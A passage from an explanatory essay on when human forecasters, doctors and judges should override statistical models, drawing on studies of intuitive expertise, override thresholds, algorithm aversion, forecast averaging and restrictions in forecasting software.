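A model can also become less accurate when conditions change, or when people use it somewhere new. Bishop and Trout discuss the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a scoring system for predicting whether violent offenders will commit more violence. Researchers developed it mainly with psychiatric patients in Canada, and later tests found that it also worked for other groups. As far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tested it in India. They argue that an Indian court with no time to test it should still prefer it to unaided judgement. The guide might do worse in India than in Canada, but the court only needs it to do better than the people who would otherwise decide.

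The same reasoning applies when conditions change. A person should still follow the model if its accuracy falls from 80% to 68% while hers falls from 70% to 60%. Her experience also comes from the old conditions and may be no better a guide to the new ones.

The argument is weaker if only the model is new to the setting. A psychiatrist who has worked in India for 20 years may know things about local offenders that nobody could learn from Canadian patients, but she may also have lacked the feedback needed to learn those things. Bishop and Trout recommend testing a rule against experts before using it for important decisions in a new field, and that would settle the question better than either side's confidence.

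A suspicion that the world has changed is usually a better reason to check the model than to override it in one case. The planner can see whether its errors have been growing and, if so, ask someone to update it. Bishop and Trout think that keeping a rule current will often matter more than working out when to depart from it. But a sudden change, such as a law that bans a product from next month, is a broken leg that affects every forecast for that product, and she should act on it at once.

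### When is a feeling of knowing better good evidence?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition can be wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuition often works well, such as fire commanders. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to explore their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

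- The environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in one intensive-care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers later identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader's hunch fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's rise, the price would already reflect it. A bail judge fails the second, at least for the people she detains.

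Feedback must also accurately reflect a person's skill. Kahneman and Klein tell of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. His predictions kept coming true, which gave him good reason to feel sure of his skill.

The strength of an intuition is not a reason to trust it over the model, because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. Skill at one task also may not carry over to another that seems similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but no good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. A planner who has learned to predict the effects of promotions shouldn't assume that she can also predict sales of new products.

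Kahneman and Klein asked when intuition deserves trust, which is a lower standard than being better than a model. Regular environments help models too. Algorithms can beat people in very predictable settings because people's attention sometimes lapses, and in very unpredictable ones because algorithms find weak cues and use them consistently. Someone who meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore still needs an advantage over the model, such as a useful cue that it doesn't have. A nurse would have good grounds to override an infection score if she was responding to something about the baby that the score left out.

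Experts seem better at noticing that a case is unusual than at knowing whether their own answer is right. A feeling that a case is odd is therefore a good reason to investigate, for example by checking the data or ordering another test, before replacing the model's answer.

### How sure should a person be?

Suppose an override gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, given everything the person knows including the model's answer, then

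average gain = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a good override gains as much as a bad one loses, a person should override the model only in the kinds of disagreement where her hit rate is credibly above 50%. If an override also takes time worth *c*, the threshold rises to (*L* + *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a good override and *L* is the loss from a bad one. With £100 at stake either way and £10 of her time, the threshold is 55%.

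The threshold can depend on the direction of the override, for example when missing a disease is nine times as harmful as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

| Override | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally costly | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model says healthy, doctor says ill | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Model says ill, doctor says healthy | 1 | 9 | 90% |

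A person can be right most of the times they overrule a model and still do serious harm. If a doctor dismisses 100 of the model's alarms and is right about 80, she avoids 80 unnecessary biopsies but misses 20 diseases. If missing one disease is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies, the net result is 80 − (20 × 9) = −100, which is as much harm as 100 unnecessary biopsies. A model designed to miss few diseases will raise many false alarms, so even someone who dismissed its alarms at random could be right most of the time.

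"Credibly" here means after allowing for luck and for how well her colleagues do. She has to choose one answer or the other, so she should go with the best available estimate, even if she isn't 95% sure that she beats the model. If wrongly overriding the model and wrongly deferring to it are equally bad, she should override it at an estimate of 55% and defer at 48%, even if neither figure clearly differs from 50%. Someone with no record should start from the results of people doing similar work.

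She should also decide which disagreements count as similar before she knows how they turn out. Otherwise, she can always say that today's case is unlike the ones she got wrong. If she defers to the model in the meantime, she can still write down what she would have done. She will learn whether she would have been right about a sales forecast, but often won't for a hiring or bail decision.

For numerical forecasts, her regression slope should also be above one half, because the size of her changes matters as well as her hit rate.

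### Limits on the size of changes

Someone who can't judge her own hit rate will find this rule hard to follow. An organisation can instead limit the damage from bad overrides, but it will then lose some of the benefit of good ones. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 units and a planner wants to change the forecast to 140.

| Arrangement | Final forecast | Error if sales are 140 | Error if sales are 100 |
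|---|---|---|---|
| Planner decides | 140 | 0 | 40 |
| Changes limited to 10 units | 110 | 30 | 10 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Model decides | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts within limits may also make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew missed by an average of 17.5 percentile points. Of those who had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, 32% chose the model. Of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

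People who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate predictions and earned larger bonuses than people who had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all. This seems to be because more of them used the model, so the result isn't evidence that their adjustments improved the forecasts. On average, people who could change forecasts by at most 10 points changed them by only 4.7 points, while people who made forecasts without seeing the model's differed from it by 18.7 points.

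In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Being allowed to make even very small adjustments made people more willing to use the model. In another experiment, people performed better over time when their adjustments were limited than when they were unlimited. Allowing small adjustments could therefore help an organisation whose staff would otherwise ignore the model, but an organisation that can simply apply the model has less to gain.

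A limit does the most harm in a true broken-leg case, which may need a large change. If a typing error in a student's file makes his forecast 40 points too low, a 10-point limit on changes still leaves it 30 points too low. Letting people make a few changes of any size would avoid this, but it would also allow their worst mistakes.

### Averaging the two forecasts

An organisation can also combine the model's forecast with the person's without deciding which is better. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations and found that a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. The combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They also considered weighting the two equally.

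An average can improve on the model even if the manager is less accurate, because some of their errors cancel out. If neither forecast is biased, then

mean squared error of the average = (*m*² + *h*² + 2*rmh*) ÷ 4

where *m* and *h* are the typical errors of the model and the human (the square roots of their mean squared errors) and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The average beats the model if this is less than *m*².

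| Correlation between errors | How much larger the human's typical error can be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 11% |

Averaging the manager's forecast with the model's works best if she makes hers before seeing the model's. If she starts from the model's forecast and changes it, averaging halves her change. Half-sized changes reduce the mean squared error whenever her slope is above 0.25, so they help many people whose full changes increase it.

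When a person's change to the model's estimate is exactly right, making only half the change still gives three quarters of the possible reduction in mean squared error. But averaging the two estimates uses the same weights in every case, which *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* identifies as a mistake, so it can leave a large error in an important case, such as the hotel's order for towels. Averaging also doesn't work directly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, although a court could average two estimates of risk before applying a cut-off.

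### Asking only about private information

The company could instead ask the planner only how much her private information, such as the hotel's order, should change the model's forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call her answer the *private information adjustment* and assume that an algorithm will then use it as an input.

Adjusting the model's forecast reduces the random error that the planner adds. To forecast towel sales directly, she has to estimate ordinary demand from past sales and then add the hotel's order. The model has already estimated ordinary demand, probably more consistently than she can. If she only adds 40 to the model's forecast, her mistakes about past sales don't affect the result.

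This helps most when her errors about ordinary demand are large compared with her errors about the effect of her private information. As a simplified example, suppose these errors are independent and typically 15 units for ordinary demand and 5 for the private information. Her direct forecast then has a typical error of √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 units, compared with 5 for the adjustment alone. If she misjudges the private information by 30 units instead, the typical errors are 33.5 for the forecast and 30 for the adjustment, so changing the question helps much less. Ibrahim and colleagues proved a similar result for their own model and found support for it in experiments with students and online workers. They also showed that the method has no advantage for someone who makes no random errors.

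This arrangement keeps the full benefit of the planner's judgment when she is right about information the model lacks, but not when she is right that the model treats data it already has incorrectly, for example because someone recorded a return as a sale. She also has to know what the model uses, or she may add 40 units for an order already in its forecast. Changing the question doesn't prevent overconfidence, since she could still say 80 when the right answer is 40.

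### Restrictions and warnings in forecasting software

*Judgmental adjustments*, part of an OTexts forecasting textbook, advises people to change a statistical forecast only when they have important extra information, to avoid small changes and to write down their reasons. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested two ways of using software to enforce this advice.

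In one experiment, 130 business students forecast a product's sales for 41 simulated months, starting from a computer's forecast. Nine of the months had a promotion, which the computer's forecast did not account for. Another seven had only rumours and colleagues' opinions. For one group, the software blocked changes below a certain size. Another group got a warning if they tried to change the forecast in a month without a promotion, and a prompt if they left it unchanged in a month with a promotion. A control group could change the forecasts freely.

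The table shows the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand before the researchers added random variation.

| Type of month | Computer's forecast | Control group | Small changes banned | Warnings and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumours | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| All | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

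The ban backfired because many people responded by making larger changes. In months with rumours, they did this after two thirds of the refusals, and 79% of the resulting changes made the forecast worse. The ban also discouraged useful changes. In months with promotions, people tried to change 65% of forecasts, compared with 76% in the control group.

Measured against actual sales, which include random variation, the group with the ban had about the same error as the control group (25.4% and 25.1%). The evidence that the ban failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Even if people obeyed the ban, it would reduce accuracy when a small change was right.

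The warnings had little effect because people went ahead with their change after about 77% of them, even though they had to press a button to confirm it. When the software prompted them to allow for a promotion, they did so about half the time. Compared with people who faced the ban, those who got this advice also thought companies would find the system less acceptable. An advantage of warnings is that someone who is right can still go ahead, though a few people may abandon a good change.

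When the rumours indicated a direction, it was correct 62.5% of the time. Yet 70% of the control group's changes in those months failed to improve the forecast, presumably partly because people changed it too much.

Asking for a reason may work better than a ban or a warning. Goodwin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Goodwin in which people who had to give reasons made fewer unnecessary changes but just as many useful ones. Even having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary changes.

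A company could also allow changes only for certain kinds of event. If the control group had been able to change forecasts only in months with promotions, and had made the same changes in those months, its average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than the computer's 22.4% and lower than that of any of the three groups. But planners could not have adjusted forecasts in other months for news such as the closure of a rival's factory.
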